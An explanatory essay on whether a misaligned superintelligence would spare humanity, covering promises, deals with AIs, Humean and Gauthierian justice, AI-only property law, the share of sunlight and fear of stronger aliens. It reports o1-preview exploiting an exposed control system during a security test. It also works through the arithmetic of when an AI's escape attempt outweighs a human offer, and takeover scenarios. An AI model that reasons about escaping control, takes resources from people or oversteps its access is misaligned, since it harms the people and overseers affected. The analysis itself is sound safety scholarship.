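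People often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to our evolutionary history. A good reputation helped our ancestors over the long run, and natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an ability to work out when cheating was safe. They don't expect AI training to produce the same dislike, because it is a different process. They add that even people often stop keeping their word when one side becomes much stronger, as when European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans.

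Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that expects a reckless company to build, within two months, a rival that would destroy both the AI and humanity. Both sides would gain from a reliable promise, and an AI that needed a deal this badly might find a way to make one. But people still couldn't tell that promise from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI would want after becoming far more intelligent.

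Trusting an AI's promise can be compared to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying makes sense only if you think the car is at least 80% likely to work. If you can't tell good cars from bad, honest sellers lose business because of dishonest ones. An AI could offer people tools for checking its promises, but people would have to trust the tools.

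The problem would be easier if each side could inspect how the other makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which reads its partner's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the partner will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two superintelligences might do something similar, but people can't yet understand an AI well enough to prove what it will do, let alone what it will do after it changes.

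Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers train them to behave like honourable people. They doubt that such a promise would bind a much more intelligent successor, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four.

Salib and Goldstein also think a single promise of peace would be unenforceable, which is why they prefer small trades that each side completes soon. Their disagreement with this argument is more about how long such trades would remain worthwhile. If AI stays near human level for decades, contracts could prevent a good deal of conflict in that time, but if it passes through that stage in a year or two, they may only postpone the problem.

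Since 2025, some researchers have proposed smaller deals with AIs that may already be misaligned. Humans might offer such an AI money or computing power if it admits that its goals differ from theirs, or helps them make other AIs safer. The AI does its part first, while humans are still in control. Humans therefore don't need to trust what it will do once it is strong, but the AI has to trust them to keep their promise.

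Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of escaping human control, which would be worth 1,000 to it, and gets nothing if it fails. Trying to escape is worth 100. If humans promise it 200 to admit its goals and give up the attempt, it should accept as long as it thinks they are at least 50% likely to keep the promise. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs a legal right to enforce contracts would make that more likely, so it could help here even if it does nothing to restrain a superintelligence. But if the AI's chance of escaping rises to 30%, trying is worth 300, and it would refuse 200 even if it were certain that humans would keep their promise.

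## Reasons to cooperate that do not depend on what humans supply

Every arrangement described so far requires people to have something that an AI wants or fears. Suppose the data centre's robots now do all the work the town used to do, and the townspeople can't damage the power line or anything else the AI relies on. If the AI still has a reason to leave them their river, that reason can't depend on what they can offer or threaten.

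### Gentle treatment without rights

David Hume considered a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to resist, or to make anyone suffer for wronging them. Hume thought compassion would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

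Hume used "justice" mostly to mean rules about property and promises, and he argued that people have such rules only because they are useful. In a war of all against all, the rules would lapse because they would serve no purpose. Families adopt them first, then whole societies, and then separate societies that benefit from dealing with one another. If the rules can spread to more groups because they are useful, they could also cover fewer groups when they stop being useful. An AI that respected the town's property while it needed maintenance workers would no longer have usefulness as a reason to do so once it had good robots.

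Intelligence doesn't help Hume's creatures. As the philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment*, they are rational enough to obey orders and resent their position, but they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights.

The gentle treatment would come from compassion, so an AI that did not care about humans would offer neither gentleness nor justice. Even among people, compassion often fails. Hume wrote that Europeans, tempted to see themselves as this superior to American Indians, abandoned both justice and humanity toward them. He thought men were strong enough as a group to deny women property, but that women had done better than the Indians because they could usually break up the men's alliance. A weak group can gain rights if some members of the stronger group take its side.

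Many philosophers reject Hume's view that justice depends on usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a tradition, going back to Immanuel Kant, in which reason itself requires us to respect persons. If so, a more capable AI might be more likely to notice the requirement, and this reason to spare people would grow with capability. But an AI could understand why taking the river is wrong and still prefer to have the water. A Kantian would call that irrational, but it wouldn't make the AI worse at achieving its goals.

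### A fair place to start bargaining

David Gauthier tried to show that even purely self-interested agents have reason to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that people gain a great deal by cooperating but are always tempted to cheat, so they look for partners who are disposed to keep agreements. It is therefore in a person's own interest to have that disposition. He held that the rules such people should follow are the ones they would have agreed to in a bargain.

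The result of a bargain depends on where each side starts, and Gauthier limited the position the stronger side may start from. Under a condition he adapted from John Locke, nobody may start from a position they improved by making someone else's worse. In the data-centre example with clumsy robots, an equal split of the gains gave a fee of 37.5, but that split started from the 15 the farms earned after the AI took the river. Gauthier's condition would return the town's starting point to 30, so the gains would total 30 (100 − 40 − 30).

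Gauthier also had a rule for dividing the gains. Each side measures what it gives up as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and they choose the deal that minimizes the larger fraction. Here each side could gain at most 30, so each gives up half of that and the fee is 45.

Unlike ordinary bargaining, the condition would ensure that people end up no worse off than if they had never interacted with the AI. Gauthier defends it on practical grounds, arguing that people have little reason to keep a deal that rests on coercion. An AI that wanted willing workers might accept this. But the condition applies only between parties who intend to cooperate. Once the robots can make 90 of the 100 by themselves, there is no fair deal to make, and under Gauthier's theory the AI has no reason to return the river.

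Critics have long objected that theories like Gauthier's leave out anyone who can neither contribute nor cause trouble, including some severely disabled people and all animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to include them. Lawrence Becker proposes a form of social insurance, which also benefits healthy people because they might one day need care. That reason doesn't apply to an AI, which knows it will never become a human. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on others contribute by building trust, which makes agreements easier to keep throughout society, but this is worth little to an AI that has no agreements with people.

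A third reply is more promising for humans. Andrew Cohen suggests that Bob might refuse to make an agreement with Jane unless she also accepts duties towards his dog. The dog has nothing to offer Jane, so her reason to accept is what she gains from Bob. Similarly, suppose two AIs can each gain 50 by working together, and only one of them cares about the town. If the one that cares refuses to work with the other until the other switches to seawater cooling, which costs 5 a year, the other still gains 45 and should agree.

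This protection still depends on care, but not every AI has to care, as long as the uncaring ones need something from those that do. Like the dog's protection, it can fail. Bob may stop insisting when his concern for the dog conflicts with his other interests, and a caring AI might abandon the town if its rival offers better terms for doing so.

### Laws that AIs need for themselves

AIs that trade with one another will want rules about property and contracts. Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters most, and that people could then live on retirement income from what they own. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 that under well-designed laws most AIs would do better by owning property and trading than by harming people, even if they didn't share human values.

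Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights, the argument from shared law doesn't rely on future trade with humans. People would only need to keep what they already own. If they kept 1% of an economy that grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as the whole economy produces today.

AIs might respect human property because they fear setting a precedent. An AI that saw others seize human property might reasonably wonder whose property would be taken next. Suppose each AI would gain 1 unit of value from a general seizure of human property, and the legal system is worth 100 units to it. The seizure is then a mistake if it raises the chance of the legal system collapsing by more than one percentage point.

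But AIs could keep the rules among themselves and leave humans out. If they all understood that the rules protected only AIs, taking human property would give no AI a reason to fear for its own. People have excluded other people in this way. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had an agreement, sometimes explicit but more often unspoken, to value one another's lives and interests above those of everyone else. Carole Pateman later applied the idea to colonists who took native peoples' land. American settlers relied on land titles in their dealings with one another, and those titles kept their value while the settlers' government was taking land from Native nations.

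Younger workers could outvote retired people and take their savings, but they don't, because they expect to be old one day, many of them love their parents, and retired people vote too. None of these reasons would apply between AIs and humans, so this case is not a counterexample.

Human property would be harder for AIs to take if it were mixed with their own. Suppose people own 5% of a company and AIs own the rest. Cancelling only the human shares would mean tampering with the register that protects every other shareholder. Separate farmland known to belong to humans would be much easier to take.

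Greater capability probably makes some kind of law more valuable to AIs, because they will have more to trade and more to lose. It may also make it easier for them to agree to exclude humans from its protection and to trust one another not to exclude anyone else. More capable AIs could therefore have more reason to maintain laws but less reason to include humans in them.

Even a law that included humans might not protect them for long. One reader of Yudkowsky's *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asks how a society could respect the property rights of dogs when nobody could tell whether a dog had been cheated in a sale. People might likewise sign away everything they owned in contracts they didn't understand.

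Someone would also have to enforce the law. Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a restriction built into the AI itself, which amounts to a form of care. This is a good objection to relying on law alone, but it is weaker where AIs enforce a rule for their own benefit and the rule happens to benefit humans too.

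### A tiny share of a large economy

Barnett also argues that an AI has less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them. As long as people run governments and power grids, they can obstruct an AI. As they lose that influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. Few of us would gain anything by attacking hunter-gatherers today, though we might if they controlled the world's major governments.

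This is a fair reason to expect fewer deliberate attacks. But people often kill wild animals without meaning to, by clearing a forest or building a road. Humans would be easier to accommodate than animals because they can agree on boundaries and move when asked. Even so, an AI that wanted their land would give something up by leaving it alone.

An AI might have to give up very little to leave Earth its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates how much of the Sun's light Earth receives. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and is a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives a fraction *r*²/(4*d*²) of the light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by only that fraction. The same fraction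 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77.

Yudkowsky answers that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. An AI that left the gap would have slightly less energy for its other goals, so it would leave it only if it had some reason to want sunlight to reach Earth. If it had such a reason, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone alive, which is a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

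A small share of a large income can also be a large amount. Suppose people need 1 unit of resources. The table shows what an AI loses by leaving them that unit under two kinds of goal. Under the first, every unit is worth the same however many the AI has. Under the second, each doubling of its resources is worth the same, so an extra unit matters less the more the AI already has.

| AI's total resources | Share that people need | Loss if every unit counts equally | Loss if every doubling counts equally |
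|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 unit | 0.15 of a doubling |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 unit | 0.0014 of a doubling |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 unit | 0.0000014 of a doubling |

The last column is the only one in which growth makes sparing people a small loss for the AI. An AI with an insatiable goal, as in the third column, loses just as much by sparing them when it has many resources as when it has few.

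Even the second kind of AI might not spare people early on. If it values human survival as much as a hundredth of a doubling of its resources, it would spare people once it had 1,000 units but not when it had 10. When an AI first becomes able to take what people have, Earth may be most of what it can reach, so sparing them would then mean giving up the largest share of its resources. Another of Yudkowsky's readers adds that energy is worth more early on, because an AI could use it to launch more probes towards distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried those stars out of reach.

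### How easily satisfied would an AI be?

An AI that needed only modest resources to achieve its goal might leave most of the solar system alone. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious.

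His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that someone had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This shows persistence at a task that people had set, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources once it had finished.

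But even one AI with an insatiable goal could threaten people, unless others restrained it. Yudkowsky adds that an easygoing AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work, since that could take the least effort.

### Caring a little

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought Arnault was a bad example because he gives money away. One put the total at around $100 million, which is over a million times the $77 in the comparison. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman have argued that a superintelligence might care about people a little, and that this might be enough for it to spare them if doing so took few enough resources. People already set aside national parks that they could have mined or built on.

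Yudkowsky's essay argues against the claim that an AI with no care for people would spare them because space is large. It leaves open whether an AI that did care would spare them. His defenders point out that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that a person asking for $77 is unlikely to be one of them. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, his money would run out after about two billion of them. One reader answers that people would be more like a founder whose company made $77 a year before Arnault took it over and built it into an empire, and who now asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Most people would see the merit of that request, but only because they already have some sense of fairness or gratitude.

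An AI might also care about humans, but too little to ensure their survival. Suppose it would pay $1 to keep you alive. That might be enough while Earth still has air and farmland. If other AIs were taking the planet apart for materials, you would need an artificial habitat, and $1 wouldn't buy one.

Another reader suggests that if training left an AI with a trace of concern for weaker beings, it might also leave a trace of other human motives, such as enjoying power over others. The AI could then mistreat people for enjoyment, using as few resources as it would need to spare them out of concern. An AI might also care about a distorted version of people, and keep them in conditions they would hate.

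When cooperating with humans would set back an AI's goal only slightly, people still need the AI to care about them, but they may need it to care less if its goal can be nearly satisfied.

### The possibility of someone stronger

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them to protect itself. However powerful it becomes, it may one day meet something stronger, such as an AI from another civilisation. If stronger agents treat others according to how those others treated the weak, the AI would be safer for having been kind to humans.

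The insurance could be very cheap. Let *c* be the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up to spare people, and suppose that a hostile stronger agent would take everything it has. Let *p* be the probability that sparing people saves the AI from this fate, and *q* the probability that sparing them brings it about, perhaps because the stronger agent wanted humans gone. Sparing people is worthwhile if

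*p* − *q* > *c*

If the only cost is Earth's sunlight, *p* has to exceed *q* by just 4.5 parts in ten billion. That sounds easy, but the AI would have to believe several things at once:

- It may meet a stronger agent.
- That agent will be able to find out how it treated weaker ones.
- The stronger agent will reward kindness to the weak more often than it punishes it.
- Humans count as the kind of weaker agent that matters.

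Nobody has evidence about how alien AIs behave, so an AI could easily conclude that *p* and *q* are about equal, or ignore probabilities this small.

The third belief is the hardest to justify. A stronger agent has its own reason to reward kindness only if it fears an agent stronger still, which must in turn fear another. If the strongest agent knew it was the strongest, it would have nothing to fear and no reason to reward anyone. The second strongest could foresee this and would have no reason either, and so on down to the weakest, just as cooperation can collapse in a game with a known last round. The incentive therefore survives only if no agent is ever confident that it is the strongest.

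One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests a less demanding version, in which alien AIs judge whether a potential partner can be trusted. Similarly, a billionaire who learned that Arnault had betrayed people who helped him would be more careful about doing business with him. The stronger alien AIs would therefore have a practical reason to look at an AI's past, even if they feared no one. But they might care only about how it had treated partners like them, just as most people would still do business with someone who poisons ants.

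The AI could also adopt a rule that protects it but leaves it free to do what it likes with humans. Suppose humans have a strength of 1, the AI has 10 and a possible alien has 100. The AI would like everyone to spare agents with a strength of at least 10. A defender of the argument can reply that the alien might set its own threshold at 50, so the AI is safe only under a rule with no threshold.

A rule that protected every weaker being would cover ants and bacteria, and would be too burdensome for almost any agent to follow. The rule needs a threshold, and people already apply one. Many who would want a more advanced species to treat humanity well still eat chickens. The best hope for humans is that agents settle on a natural threshold that includes humans, such as the ability to understand and keep an agreement. But stronger agents might find a more demanding ability just as natural.

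An AI's successors are a more concrete example of stronger agents, since developers replace their models often. AIs that expect newer ones to surpass them might support a rule against harming those left behind, much as people look after the old partly because they expect to grow old. Humans could benefit from the rule as the first generation to fall behind, but AIs could limit it to retired AIs. If they didn't, following the rule might take more resources with every generation. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagines a future AI called GPT-100 refusing to spare Earth because all the GPT-99s would then want one too. An AI would also lack this reason to support the rule if it expected never to be replaced, or to design successors that share its goals.

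Even if this reasoning works, it gives the AI a reason to leave people only as much as a stronger agent would check for. If the alien checked only for survivors, the AI could keep a few thousand people in a small reserve and use the rest of the planet.

Greater capability could at first strengthen this reason, because an AI that travels further is more likely to meet other agents, but would later weaken it if the AI explored widely and found none. One reply is that ruling out stronger agents might take millions of years, by which time Earth would be a trivial part of what the AI controlled. But this would help people only if the AI had been cautious enough to spare them at the start, when Earth was most of what it had.
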